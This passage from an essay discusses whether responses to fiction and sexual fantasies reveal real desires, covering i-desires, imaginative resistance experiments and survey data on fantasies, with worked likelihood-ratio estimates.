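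The main objection is Currie's Thatcher case. If the viewer simply desires that Thatcher die, the real murder should satisfy that desire, but it does not. Spaulding could reply that a murder in the viewer's living room is not a fictional event, which she defines as one that happens in every possible world where someone tells the story as known fact. This reply works, but it makes the story part of what the viewer wants again, so the remaining difference from the change-of-content view is fairly small. That difference matters for explaining why a reader can want Charlotte to live and be content with the book, but much less for finding out whether Nora wants real criminals to escape.

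### Why audiences stay seated and children do not

In *West Side Story*, Chino takes a gun and goes looking for Tony, the young hero. The audience wants Tony to be safe, but nobody calls the police. If people saw the same thing happen in the street and wanted the same outcome, some of them would do something. Supporters of i-desires say the audience stays seated because it has no real desire to act on.

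Kind thinks real desires explain this just as well. Someone driving to the airport may want a friend's plane to have left on time but can do nothing about it. She also cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who says real desires normally lead to action only when they combine with real beliefs. The audience imagines that Tony is in danger but does not believe it, so its desire has no belief to combine with.

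Children at play act on what they imagine, as when a child pretending to be a dog crawls about and says "woof". Doggett and Egan explain this by proposing that an i-desire combines with imagining, as a desire combines with a belief. Spaulding objects that if i-desires always tend to make people pretend, theatre audiences must constantly be holding back an urge to act out a rescue, and she notices no such urge in herself. If audiences' i-desires are exceptions, the exceptions would outnumber the normal cases, because people watch and read stories more often than they play pretend.

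Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich explain pretence without i-desires. On their account, a child pretending to be a dog has a real desire to behave roughly as a dog would, and real beliefs about how dogs behave. David Velleman complained that this makes children "depressingly unchildlike", as if they stood outside the game and planned their performance. Kind replies that the desire need not be conscious. She adds that it is hard to explain what pretending children do in terms of i-desires. A child pretending to be a bird flaps her arms. If she has an i-desire to fly, she ought to try harder, with running starts and jumps. If she has only an i-desire to flap her arms, it is hard to see why her imagination would stop at flapping.

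On Nichols and Stich's account, Nora's role-play expresses a real desire, but it is a desire to pretend, and so a content want. When she orders her ministers to double the grain tax, she wants to behave within the game roughly as a tyrant would, and she believes that tyrants raise taxes.

Scarantino rejects the assumption, shared by Walton and most of his critics, that emotions about fiction do not motivate people. Many critics say that Charles is really afraid of the slime and that fear need not motivate. Scarantino holds that fear always motivates, including in the cinema. A motivated person has a goal, prepares for it mentally and physically, and pursues it if circumstances allow. Charles's tense muscles and racing pulse prepare him to avoid a threat. He stays because he has stronger reasons to keep watching: he is also excited, curious about the ending and perhaps impressed by the special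 effects. A nervous flyer likewise stays in his seat because he wants his holiday. Some viewers do cover their eyes or walk out. In Scarantino's view, fiction changes how people regulate their emotions, but those emotions still motivate them.

The argument is strongest for fear, because the body visibly prepares to act. It is weaker for siding with a villain, because a viewer's body doesn't visibly prepare to help Tony over a fence. Covering one's eyes is also ambiguous, because it blocks the sight of the slime but would do little against the slime itself. Walton suggested that people who leave the cinema fear the depiction or the unpleasant experience. Scarantino finds this strained, because Charles says he is afraid of the slime.

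On Scarantino's view, people who cannot act on an emotion towards a fictional character may act on it towards something similar in real life. Charles, for example, locks his doors when he gets home. A reader who admires Atticus Finch, the lawyer who confronts racism in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, may become interested in real civil rights heroes. Similarly, a viewer who admires Tony might warm to real gangsters. Scarantino offers these cases as illustrations and does not measure how often this happens. If it were common, people who watched mafia dramas would come to differ from people who did not, and their viewing would be better evidence of what they want.

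### What each account lets an observer infer

The three accounts disagree about Nora's state of mind, but they agree about what would satisfy it.

| Account | What the viewer has when Tony runs | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| I-desire | An imagined want that Tony escape | Tony escapes in the story |
| Change of content | A real desire that, in *The Sopranos*, Tony escape | Tony escapes in the story |
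| Desire about something non-actual | A real desire that Tony escape | Tony, a fictional character, escapes |

A real mob boss's escape from a courthouse would satisfy none of these. If Nora also wanted the real boss to escape, that would be a second want, and none of the accounts includes the claim that it comes with the first. Spaulding states directly that a desire for a fictional event to occur "has no implications for our desires about real events".

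This is logically right, but wearing a team's scarf does not imply wanting the team to win either, and most people who wear one do want that. The three accounts do not establish how often the two wants occur together, and the likelihood ratio depends on that.

*Longings in Limbo* (Roelofs, 2021), which defends the idea of i-desires, or imagined wants, distinguishes two ways a want can enter a story. Sometimes people bring in what they already want, just as readers of Sherlock Holmes bring in their belief that humans have kidneys. At other times their imagined want differs from their real wants or contradicts them. Someone watching the film *JFK* may want the prosecution of Clay Shaw, a real man accused of conspiracy, to succeed, but be glad that the real prosecution failed, because the case against him was baseless. A viewer who hopes that real gangsters escape and a viewer who hopes that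 the police catch them can both cheer for Tony at the same moment.

Suppose 95% of viewers who want real mob bosses to escape root for Tony Soprano, and 90% of other viewers do too. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.06, so rooting for Tony is very weak evidence that a viewer wants real mob bosses to escape. These figures are hypothetical, but there are reasons to expect the second one to be high. The philosopher Noël Carroll argues that writers direct an audience's sympathy by emphasising a character's better qualities. The mobsters around Tony are worse than he is, so viewers who look for someone to support choose him. If Carroll is right, they may be applying their ordinary moral standards when they do.

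Philosophers have proposed other explanations for why people who disapprove of crime often root for fictional villains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Kieran thinks people feel free to sympathise with an immoral character because they suppose the fictional world has different moral rules. Katie Tullmann thinks such characters fascinate people first, and sympathy follows. These explanations could all be partly true of different viewers, and none of them requires a viewer to wish real criminals well.

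### Answering for whom we root for

But people do not treat their sympathies in fiction as harmless. In Woody Allen's film *Match Point*, a former tennis professional murders his pregnant mistress because she is pressing him to leave his wife. Kind wanted him to escape the police, and was later bothered by how sympathetic she had found him. People also judge each other's sympathies. Kind would think less of a friend who did not care whether Tinker Bell lived, and she would be disturbed if someone in the audience wanted the fairy dead. In her survey, she adds that most of us would be uneasy if a child pretending to be a mother smothered her doll.

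Kind argues that these reactions make little sense if only i-desires are involved, because we don't usually hold people responsible for what they merely imagine. She draws on a similar argument about emotion by the philosopher Richard Moran. He argued that someone can learn something disturbing about himself from how he responds to a film, which would be hard to explain if the response had nothing to do with his real character. Kind considers violent and sexual imaginings as a possible exception, since people do take those seriously. She answers that we are troubled by the person's real attitude to the imagining, such as enjoying it.

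This is a serious objection to the view that wants about fiction reveal nothing about a person. It would be odd if Nora's sympathies were completely separate from the rest of her. Roelofs, though a defender of i-desires, accepts that responses to fiction can be revealing, but points out that people also resist such judgements, often insisting that what they want in imagination is separate from what they really want. A good account should explain both reactions.

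Roelofs explains them by the loose rules that govern desire. What we see depends on what is in front of us, and what we believe ought to depend on the evidence. Imagination lifts these restrictions, so it is usually easy to tell seeing from visualising, and believing from imagining. Desire has fewer restrictions to lift, because people can properly want things that are impossible or that they will never pursue. A want that arises in a story may therefore not differ much from a real one. Roelofs concludes that many of these states lie somewhere between desire and i-desire, with no fact that settles which they are. This would also explain why people cannot tell the two apart by looking inward. If Roelofs is right, there may be no definite answer, even for Nora, to whether she "really" wants the boss to escape.

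Even if Kind is right that the desires are real, it does not follow that they extend to real cases. In one of her own examples, she wanted a detective in the police drama *The Wire* to get away with an illegal wiretap on a drug dealer. But she reports that in real life she does not want the police to use illegal methods or to have wider powers.

Such a response may reveal something other than a wish for the events to happen. Kind's worry about *Match Point* was that she could sympathise with a murderer, not that she might favour murder. Nora might learn from her viewing that she forgives a great deal in a man who is kind to his children. That would be a fact about her, and perhaps a useful one for her friends to know, but they would learn little from it about whether she wants crime families to run the city.

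Unusual sympathies, like rare tastes, may be better evidence than common ones. Very few people at *Peter Pan* want Tinker Bell to die, although someone who does may only be a parent who is bored with the play. An observer who knew whom each viewer rooted for could at least look for the unusual cases, but a viewing record does not contain that information. Nora's brother watches the same episode to the end because he hopes the police will catch the boss, and his viewing record is the same as hers.

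## When readers refuse to accept a story's morals

Nora and her brother disagree about the boss, but if a narrator interrupted the episode to say that the boss was right to have a witness strangled, both would probably think the narrator or the writer had strange morals. They wouldn't conclude that strangling witnesses is right in the world of the drama. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance, meaning people's difficulty or unwillingness in imagining what a story asks them to, especially a moral claim they reject. If people keep their own morals even inside fiction, what they refuse to accept might tell an observer more about their values than what they enjoy.

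David Hume described this refusal in 1757. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, he had little trouble with ancient poems in which princesses carry water from the spring and kings cook for themselves. But when a poet described vicious conduct without marking it as blameworthy, Hume could not share the poet's feelings and wrote that he "never can relish the composition". He objected more to the missing blame than to the vice. So a mafia drama full of murders need not provoke resistance, as long as its writers don't present the murders as right.

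### Four puzzles about one shooting

Brian Weatherson's story "Death on a Freeway", from *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004), is a standard example. Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a freeway, holding up traffic. Craig takes a gun from his glovebox and shoots them both. Other drivers drive over the bodies, and traffic returns to normal speed. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing, because the couple should have argued somewhere out of the way.

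Most readers accept everything up to the last sentence. Weatherson finds four puzzles in their reaction to it:

- **Imaginative:** Why do readers struggle to imagine that Craig did right, when they imagined the rest so easily?
- **Fictionality:** An author can usually make something true in a story just by writing it. Why doesn't that work here?
- **Phenomenological:** Why does the sentence jar?
- **Aesthetic:** Why does the sentence seem to make the story worse?

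Accepting that something happens in a story is easy to confuse with imagining it. Someone who reads a plot summary of *Oedipus* accepts that Oedipus discovers he has married his mother, but may not imagine it. Someone watching the play may imagine that he never finds out, without taking this to be part of the story.

### Inability, unwillingness or bad examples

Some philosophers think readers cannot imagine what the author asks them to. Kendall Walton points out that an act is right or wrong because of other facts about it, such as whom it harms, and suspects that we cannot imagine this dependence working differently. In Weatherson's story about a shooting in traffic, none of the other facts could make the shooting right, so he cannot make it right by adding a sentence that says it was. Weatherson extends the idea beyond morality. An author who describes an object exactly like a common knife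 cannot make it a television by calling it one. Covering nonmoral cases like this counts in the account's favour.

Tamar Gendler objected to explanations based on impossibility because she thought people could imagine impossible things. To show this, she wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. But the psychologist Jessica Black reports in *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, a post about her laboratory's work, that people found this at least as hard to imagine as a standard moral case. That case was Walton's one-line story in which Giselda is right to kill her baby because it is a girl.

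Gendler thinks readers reject a story's morals because they are unwilling to imagine them as true. Readers of realistic fiction carry facts between the real world and the story. They assume that a hospital drama set in San Francisco has the city's real weather, and they may come away believing what its doctors say about thyroid disease. When an author seems to endorse killing a baby girl, readers feel that they are being asked to endorse it in the real world too, and they refuse. In two large studies, Black's laboratory found that people were less willing than able to imagine morally deviant scenarios, as Gendler's view predicts. For most other scenarios, the gap between willingness and ability was small or absent.

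Unwillingness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. In *Morality and the imagination*, Black and Barnes (2020) asked people to describe worlds of their own, including one where Giselda did the right thing. Participants wrote more about Giselda's world than about the others, but were more likely to think they had failed to describe a world where the claim was true. People who didn't want to try would be unlikely to write more. The result also counts against the idea that readers resist only because they distrust the author, since the participants made up these worlds themselves.

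*The Cognitive Architecture of Imaginative Resistance*, by Miyazono and Liao, describes Gregory Currie's explanation, which uses i-desires, the proposed imaginative counterparts of desires. Currie notes that people can easily suppose, for the sake of argument, that killing baby girls is right. Supposing this needs only the imaginative counterpart of belief, but to imagine it fully, a reader must also i-desire that such killings happen. Currie holds that people can easily imagine what they don't believe but cannot easily i-desire what they don't desire. Most readers don't want baby girls to die, so they resist fully imagining that killing them is right.

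Dustin Stokes replied with one of Walton's examples, a story whose author insists that a feeble knock-knock joke is hilarious. Readers resist that claim too, but they have no desires about whether the joke is funny, so a missing desire can't explain their resistance. Stokes proposed that resistance depends on what people want themselves to want.

If Currie is right, Nora's hope that the boss escapes reveals more about her, because she could not easily have it without a real desire behind it. But his own Thatcher example suggests that the hope and the desire can be quite different, since he would hope for Thatcher's murder in the drama but be horrified if it really happened. He could reply that a milder real desire, such as wanting her out of office, supports the hope. But then someone who knew about the hope still wouldn't know which real desire was behind it.

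A third group of philosophers doubts that anything special needs explaining. Kathleen Stock argues that the sentence about Giselda baffles readers only because it lacks a context. Readers could make sense of the claim if every girl in Giselda's town who was allowed to live faced unspeakable slavery. Cain Todd argues in *Imaginability, Morality, and Fictional Truth* (2009) that what people can imagine naturally varies with their commitments, and that people who believe in objective moral facts may resist more than others. Black's experience gives these doubts some support, since she spent hours looking for short passages of published fiction that explicitly present a wrong as right and found only one she could use, in Haruki Murakami's *1Q84*.

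Critics reply that Stock overlooks an unstated clause, "that's all", which Weatherson had already pointed out in such stories. Giselda killed her baby only because it was a girl. Adding slavery to the story replaces the case that puzzled readers with an easier one. Another possible explanation for the rarity of explicit examples is that novelists know readers react badly to such sentences.

### What the experiments found

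Experiments find resistance outside philosophers' examples too, but they also show that context matters. In *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014) gave 107 students a short story in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him for eternity, and Zeus declares the trick just. The more strongly students personally disagreed with Zeus, the less they accepted that the trick was right in the world of the story (a correlation of 0.50) and the harder they found it to imagine (0.39). Among the 33 students asked how familiar they were with Greek myth, those who knew it better tended to accept the claim more (0.52) and imagine it more easily (0.54).

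Students' own verdicts correlated at 0.50 with their verdicts within the story, so the two shared about a quarter of their variation. This is weaker evidence that refusal tracks real values than it looks, because the students gave their own verdicts on the same mint leaf, minutes after answering the questions about the story. The study doesn't establish how they judge people who trick their partners in real life.

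In their second study, Liao and colleagues had thirty people read the same plot in two genres. A religious leader announces that the youngest girl must be sacrificed to bring back the light, and her mother hands over the baby. One version was a police procedural set in Texas in 2010, and the other was an Aztec creation myth. Readers rated their agreement that the mother did the right thing on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 3.03 for the Texas mother and 4.17 for the Aztec mother. They agreed that each mother believed she was doing right, with averages of 5.60 and 5.93.

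The same people, with the same values, therefore gave different verdicts depending on the genre. Their verdicts shifted from mild rejection to near neutrality, since 4 is the middle of the scale. Readers may also have assumed that in a creation myth the sacrifice actually renews the sun. If so, they applied their ordinary values to different facts, and accepting the mother's choice would not show that they had set those values aside.

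Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, asked whether readers resist moral claims because they are moral or merely because they are strange. They recruited 1,216 people online and analysed answers from 845, after excluding the rest for reasons such as failing an attention test. Each person read one of 24 short passages. Half made an evaluative claim, about morality, humour or beauty, and half made a descriptive one. Each claim came in four strengths. In one passage, a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches was "somewhat beautiful" in the mildest version and one of the most beautiful works ever made in the strongest.

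Participants also rated how unusual the claim was, how much a world where it was true would differ from ours, and how surprised they would be to find it true. The researchers combined these ratings into a weirdness score. In the table, higher averages mean more resistance, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Average, evaluative claims | Average, descriptive claims | Variation explained by weirdness | Further variation explained by type of claim |
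|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true in the fiction? | 4.48 | 2.89 | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| Is it difficult to imagine? | 4.56 | 3.95 | 27.0% | 1.9% |
| Is it possible to imagine? | 3.91 | 3.25 | 24.2% | 2.6% |

Readers who say that a claim is hard to imagine are mostly reporting that it is strange, while those who deny that it is true in the story are more likely to be applying their own standards. Those standards include taste in jokes and paintings, so even this denial is not specifically moral. Weirdness and type of claim together explain less than a fifth of the variation in what people accepted as true, so other influences could account for much of the rest.

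People differ in how strongly they show imaginative resistance. Black and Barnes developed a questionnaire to measure it, described in *Measuring the unimaginable*, and found that people who are easily disgusted tend to resist more. According to Black, concern about moral purity predicts resistance even better. When her laboratory asks people how able and how willing they are to imagine a scenario, the answers range from 0 to 100, even for fantasy worlds with dragons.

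*Emotion in imaginative resistance* (2021) reports three later studies, with 176, 167 and 210 participants. Participants resisted the idea that a harmful act could be acceptable in the world of a story, whatever the author claimed, but had no trouble imagining that the person who did it thought it acceptable. Resistance was greatest among people who felt worse when they imagined harm and who scored lower on either anxiety or psychopathy. The link with psychopathy suggests that refusal is related to character, but the link with anxiety is a reason to be careful about judging character this way, since calm people don't necessarily have better morals than nervous ones.

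### Enjoying what one condemns

These experiments distinguish between accepting that a character holds a moral view and agreeing with it. Nora can readily accept that the mafia boss thinks the killing is justified while refusing to accept that it is. However, none of the experiments measured whether people enjoyed the stories, so evidence that people can enjoy a story while rejecting its morals has to come from elsewhere.

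Anne Eaton uses the term "rough heroes" for protagonists such as Hannibal Lecter, whose grave vices are part of who they are. The audience is neither asked to forgive these vices nor given reason to excuse them, but sides with the heroes anyway. Eaton argues that viewers must feel the tension between condemning the hero and liking him to appreciate the work properly. On her account, a viewer who saw nothing wrong in Lecter's murders would miss much of what makes the film good, so part of the enjoyment depends on still judging the murders wrong.

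An observer who inferred approval from enjoyment would therefore conclude that some viewers approve of acts they condemn. When Nora's colleagues ask about the strangled witness, she says the scene was superb and the killing vile. She sees no conflict between these judgments, and neither is about what she wants to happen in her own city.

Enjoying a story is not entirely separate from accepting its morals, because moral disgust can spoil enjoyment. In *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), Walton gives the example of Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will*, which celebrates the Nazi Party. Disgust may stop viewers from noticing any beauty in the film. A low rating can therefore come from moral refusal, but it can equally come from boredom. High ratings are no easier to interpret, since they can come from people who accept a film's morals, people who reject them and people who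 never thought about them.

Ordinary people infer desires from fantasies, and they judge some imagined acts more harshly than others. *Imagining wrong* (2017) reports experiments, the first three with 250, 375 and 321 participants, in which people judged characters who committed an offence in real life, watched it on film or only imagined it. Participants were more willing to excuse imagined harm than imagined "impurity", meaning abnormal acts involving the body, which they took to be a better sign of bad character. Black notes that they also expected someone who had imagined an act to desire it more afterwards than someone who had watched it or played it in a video game. These findings describe what participants believed, and they had no way of checking whether they were right.

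### Is refusal better evidence?

A reader who rejects the claim that Craig did right is at least making a moral judgement, whereas someone who enjoys a story about a shooting may be responding to the suspense. Kim and colleagues even suggest that such resistance could be a partial measure of how central a commitment is to a person.

Suppose 90% of readers who think it wrong to kill witnesses reject the narrator's praise of the boss, and 30% of readers who don't think it wrong also reject it, because they find the line clumsy. Readers who think the killing is wrong are then three times as likely to reject the praise, so rejecting it is evidence that a reader holds the ordinary moral view. If both groups enjoy the drama equally often, enjoyment isn't evidence either way.

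But almost everyone thinks it wrong to kill witnesses, so an observer learns little from seeing Nora refuse the praise. The observer would learn more if she accepted it, because acceptance is seven times as likely among people who don't think such killings wrong (70% against 10%). Even so, if such people make up 1% of the population, a group of 1,000 contains 10 of them, of whom 7 accept the praise, along with 99 of the other 990. About 93% of those who accept it therefore think such killings wrong.

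The evidence would be weaker still in a genre such as Aztec myth, where perhaps only half of the people with ordinary morals would object to the killing. People with unusual morals would then be at most twice as likely to accept it as everyone else.

Other people accept a story's morals because they never think to question them. Bradford Skow gives the example of *My Side of the Mountain*, a children's novel in which a fourteen-year-old runs away to live alone in the Catskill Mountains. Months later his father finds him, is impressed, and goes home the next day. Skow didn't question this when he first read the book, though he thinks many readers would call it bad parenting if they stopped to consider it. He concludes that people resist a moral judgement only when the question of whether it is correct stands out to them. Nora could follow sixty episodes without asking whether the boss treats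 his accountant fairly.

Accepting a story's morals also means less when nobody could seriously adopt them. *Real Moral Options and Imaginative Resistance* (2026) argues that readers accept the morals of Homer's *Iliad* fairly easily because they don't see those morals as ones they could live by, but strongly resist contemporary fiction that presents racism or Russian imperial aggression as justified. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea on readers. If it is correct, refusals are most informative about outlooks that a reader might encounter and adopt, which are also the ones an observer has most reason to ask about.

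Refusals can also mislead observers about what a person values. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences are less willing to side with wicked heroines, such as Amy Dunne in *Gone Girl*, than with equally wicked heroes, because the women also break expectations about how women should behave. A viewer who takes to Hannibal Lecter but not to Amy Dunne may be revealing a view about women rather than about murder. The refusal would still reflect the viewer's values, but an observer could easily misidentify which ones.

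Quitting a story is even harder to interpret. Black stopped watching *Breaking Bad*, a series about a chemistry teacher who makes drugs, after six episodes. She thought the show was great and didn't believe its makers approved of the teacher, but she did not want to engage with such a realistic picture of immorality. A viewing record would show only that she stopped, as it would for someone who was bored or whose subscription had run out.

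An observer could remove several of these confounds by comparing one person's reactions to two remarks in the same story. Suppose Nora accepts the narrator's remark that the boss was right to lie to the police to protect his nephew, but rejects the remark that he was right to have the witness killed. The genre, the quality of the writing and her general ability to imagine are the same for both remarks, so they can't easily explain the difference. One remark may still be stranger than the other, and the observer would need to measure that separately, as Kim and colleagues did.

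Even a clean comparison of this kind is evidence about what Nora judges right, which can differ from what she wants. As Black says, "We can be tempted by things we know are wrong." People are probably less likely to want things they condemn, so a refusal should slightly lower the probability that Nora wants crime families to run her city, but can't rule it out.

Most readers who refuse to accept a story's morals do so silently, but a role-player can write her refusal into the story. When the chatbot narrates that the tyrant was right to starve the city, Nora keeps the famine but changes the line to say that he believed he was right.

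## Sexual fantasies compared with sexual wishes

Nora owns dark romances, which she can't rewrite the way she can rewrite a chatbot's lines. She has three times read one in which a woman falls in love with her kidnapper. It seems very unlikely that Nora wants to be kidnapped. An observer doesn't have to rely on intuition alone, because psychologists have asked thousands of people about their sexual fantasies, and some also asked whether people wanted those fantasies to come true.

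*The Difference Between a Sexual Fantasy and a Sexual Desire* (Lehmiller, 2021) distinguishes sexual fantasies, desires and behaviours, which people often confuse. A sexual fantasy is a thought that arouses someone while they are awake, a sexual desire is something they want to do, and a sexual behaviour is something they do. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, someone might agree to a partner's suggestion without ever having imagined or wanted it. A sexual desire in this sense is a wish for something to happen in real life, usually with the person taking part.

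### Fantasies of submission

*What Exactly Is an Unusual Sexual Fantasy?* (Joyal, Cossette and Lapierre, 2015) surveyed 1,516 adults in Quebec, who rated their interest in 55 fantasies from 0 to 7. Being dominated sexually was a fantasy for 64.6% of the women and 53.3% of the men. These figures count everyone who gave a rating of 3 ("weak") or higher, so they include people with only a slight interest.

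The ratings don't show whether anyone wanted the fantasy to come true, but answers to an open question give some evidence. It invited people to write down their favourite fantasy if it was not on the list. Of the 158 women who wrote one, 18.8% (about 30) described a fantasy about their own submission, and about half of these women said they would not want it to happen in real life.

The "half" is therefore about fifteen women. The open question wasn't about real life, so the others may have felt the same way and not thought to mention it. But women who had just described such a fantasy may have wanted to reassure the researcher, or themselves.

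People who fantasised about being dominated also tended to fantasise about dominating someone else, with a correlation of 0.50. If each fantasy were a wish, many of the same people would want both to dominate and to be dominated. Some people do enjoy both, but the submission fantasy was also associated with having more, or more intense, fantasies of every kind. It accounted for 16% of the variation in people's total scores. Having this fantasy is therefore partly a sign of an active erotic imagination.

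### Imagined force

Bivona and Critelli (2009), in *The nature of women's rape fantasies*, asked 355 women students about fantasies that met the legal definition of rape. Of these women, 62% had had such a fantasy, and their median frequency was about four times a year. Of the fantasies, 45% were completely erotic, 9% were completely aversive, and 46% were both erotic and aversive.

Joyal and colleagues found a much lower figure, 28.9% of women, for fantasies about being forced to have sex. The fantasy was about as common among men, at 30.7%. The surveys had different respondents and asked different questions. The students answered a checklist covering eight types of forced-sex fantasy, whereas the Quebec questionnaire had one statement on the subject, and respondents had to report at least a weak interest to be counted.

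Such a fantasy does not imply that a woman wants to be raped. She decides what happens in the fantasy and can stop it whenever she likes, while a victim of rape has no such control. The mixed feelings also show that a person can be aroused by a fantasy without simply enjoying it. *Sexual Arousal in Men Who Have Sex Exclusively with Men* describes Renaud and Byers's distinction between positive sexual thoughts, which people find acceptable and pleasant, and negative ones, which they find unacceptable and unpleasant. A negative thought can still arouse the person who has it.

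*Women's rape fantasies* (2012) tested three explanations for these fantasies other than a wish for the event, using a sample of the same size, also of women students. The data did not support the explanation that imagining force lets a woman enjoy sex without blaming herself for it. There was moderate support for the idea that the fantasies express a wish to be desirable, and the most support for the idea that they reflect openness to sexual experience in general. Women who had these fantasies more often also had consensual fantasies more often and had higher self-esteem.

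If the desirability explanation is right for some women, their fantasy comes from a wish to be attractive, not a wish for the events they imagine. Similarly, Freud's orphan daydreamed about inheriting a business but wanted a loving home.

### Orientation and attraction

Same-sex fantasies can also be compared with how people describe their orientation. In Quebec, 36.9% of women had fantasised about sex with a woman, but only about 19% called themselves lesbian or bisexual. Among men, 20.6% had fantasised about sex with a man, while 89.5% called themselves heterosexual. Lesbian and bisexual women could therefore make up at most about half of the women who reported the fantasy, and men who did not call themselves heterosexual could make up at most about half of the men who did.

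However, people can want sexual experiences that don't match their declared orientation. A woman might call herself heterosexual because she falls in love only with men, and still want to sleep with a woman once. A man might avoid the word "bisexual" because he is ashamed of it or afraid of how his family would react. The figures therefore show that fantasy is an unreliable guide to the orientation people claim, but not how many people would decline the experience itself.

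Research on asexual people, who generally feel no sexual attraction to others, tests more directly whether fantasy requires attraction. *Sexual Fantasy and Masturbation Among Asexual Individuals* (Yule et al., 2017) compared 351 asexual people with 388 sexual people and found a large overlap in what they fantasised about. The two groups were equally likely to fantasise about fetishes or BDSM (bondage, discipline, dominance, submission, sadism and masochism).

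However, asexual participants were more likely never to have had a sexual fantasy. Those who did have fantasies were more likely to say that these involved no other people, and their written accounts more often described activities they took no part in. Imagining a scene without being in it is similar to following a character in a story.

Having sexual fantasies is therefore some evidence of sexual attraction, since people without the attraction are less likely to have them, but it is far from conclusive. *Deepening Sexual Desire and Erotic Fantasies Research in the ACE Spectrum* (Nimbi, Appia and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 1,041 Italians who identified as asexual or with a related identity. Those who called themselves asexual fantasised less often than the others, who included people who feel attraction rarely or only after forming a close bond. Feeling sexual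 attraction also differs from wanting sex. In the asexual group, 43% had had sexual intercourse, and some of them may have wanted it for closeness or to make a partner happy.

### When people want what they imagine

Other evidence connects fantasy and wish much more closely. Lehmiller surveyed 4,175 Americans and asked them to describe their favourite sexual fantasy of all time. In *Seven Fascinating Facts About Sexual Fantasies*, Lehmiller (2018) reports that more than three-quarters wanted to act on it and fewer than one in four had done so. In a later article, he puts the share who want to act on their favourite fantasy at about four in five and says he has found this in every study of fantasy he has done. Most people who had acted on theirs said the experience was at least as good as they had expected.

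An observer who knew only a person's favourite sexual fantasy would have to guess that the person wanted it in real life, because that would be the best guess available. This counts strongly against the view that fantasies and wishes are unrelated.

But a favourite fantasy isn't typical. Suppose each of 100 people has ten fantasies, and 80 of them want their favourite to happen and none of the others. Then 80% of the favourites are wishes, but only 8% of all 1,000 fantasies are. Lehmiller himself thinks that most of the fantasies people have over a lifetime probably never become desires, particularly those they have only once.

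The four-in-five figure is also a final probability, not a likelihood ratio. To find the ratio, a researcher would also have to ask people whether they wanted the fantasies that others had named.

The people who did not want their favourite fantasy gave many reasons. Some fantasies were physically impossible, illegal, harmful or against the person's values. Others were frightening, lacked a willing partner or seemed likely to disappoint in reality. Someone without a willing partner may want the fantasy very much, so answering "no" in a survey or refusing McCormick's genie doesn't prove that the person lacks the desire.

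Studies of behaviour also find a connection. Stefanska, Longpré and Rogerson (2022), in *Relationship Between Atypical Sexual Fantasies, Behavior, and Pornography Consumption*, gave 139 adults in the United Kingdom the same list of 55 fantasies, then a second list that reworded each fantasy as a statement about what they had done. Total scores on the two lists had a very high correlation of 0.83.

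Total scores for fantasy and experience can agree even when the individual items don't. Somebody who often imagines sex on a deserted beach and often has sex at home would score fairly high on both. The match was looser for single items. Among women, 48.7% had moderate or strong fantasies of being dominated, and 34.9% reported a moderate or strong level of experience with it. Among men, 39.6% fantasised about sex with two women, but only 8.9% reported having had it.

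Experience was sometimes more common than fantasy. More women reported moderate or strong experience of being spanked (30.1%) than fantasies about it (20.4%), and the researchers had not asked whether the women welcomed it. About a quarter of both sexes also reported moderate or strong experience of sex with a celebrity or other well-known person. This is hard to believe and suggests that some people were still answering about their fantasies when they filled in the second list, which would have raised the correlation.

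The figures are lower when the theme and the behaviour match more closely. *BDSM and masochistic sexual fantasies in women with borderline personality disorder* reports correlations of about 0.25 to 0.50 between masochistic fantasies and real experience of BDSM in its comparison group of healthy women. The two therefore share between 6% and 25% of their variation, which is a real connection but leaves most of the differences between women unexplained.

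Many more people fantasise about BDSM than practise it. *The Prevalence of Paraphilic Interests in the Czech Population* (Bártová, Androvičová and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which about 60% of people had such fantasies, while national surveys found that 10% of people in the United States and 1.7% in Australia had experience of BDSM. These low figures for behaviour don't show that the wish is rare, since most of Lehmiller's participants wanted their favourite fantasy but had not acted on it.

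### A worked estimate

The figures for submission allow a rough calculation of how strongly a fantasy indicates a wish. Assume that 64.6% of 1,000 women have the fantasy, as in Quebec, and that half of those want it to happen. The calculation also assumes that 2% of the women without the fantasy want it to happen, although no survey provides that figure.

| | Want it | Don't want it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
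| Have the fantasy | 323 | 323 | 646 |
| Don't have the fantasy | 7 | 347 | 354 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 women who want what the fantasy depicts, 98% have the fantasy, compared with 48% of the 670 who don't want it. The likelihood ratio for having the fantasy is 0.98 / 0.48, or about 2. Learning that a woman has the fantasy therefore raises the probability that she wants what it depicts from 33% to 50%.

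Lacking the fantasy is much stronger evidence that a woman doesn't want it. Only about 2% of the women who want it lack the fantasy, compared with 52% of those who don't want it, a ratio of about 0.04. If a woman lacks the fantasy, the probability that she wants it falls from 33% to 2%.

The ratio is only illustrative because it depends on the "half", which comes from about thirty women who chose to describe a submissive fantasy. The calculation applies that share to every woman who rated her interest as weak or stronger, and it assumes that every woman who didn't reject the fantasy wants it.

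| Share of women with the fantasy who want it | Ratio for having the fantasy | Ratio for lacking it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 0.02 |

Even if four in five women with the fantasy wanted the event, the share Lehmiller found for favourite fantasies, the ratio would be only 3.6. It can't go much higher while so many women who don't want the event imagine it, for the same reason that we can learn little about people from their watching a popular drama.

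The ratio for lacking the fantasy depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of the women without it want the experience. If 10% did, that ratio would be about 0.2 instead of 0.04, while the ratio for having the fantasy would fall only from 2.0 to 1.8. A machine would also have difficulty using the absence of a fantasy as evidence, because it can check whether a woman has bought a novel about submission but not whether she has fantasized about it.

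### Aggressive fantasies

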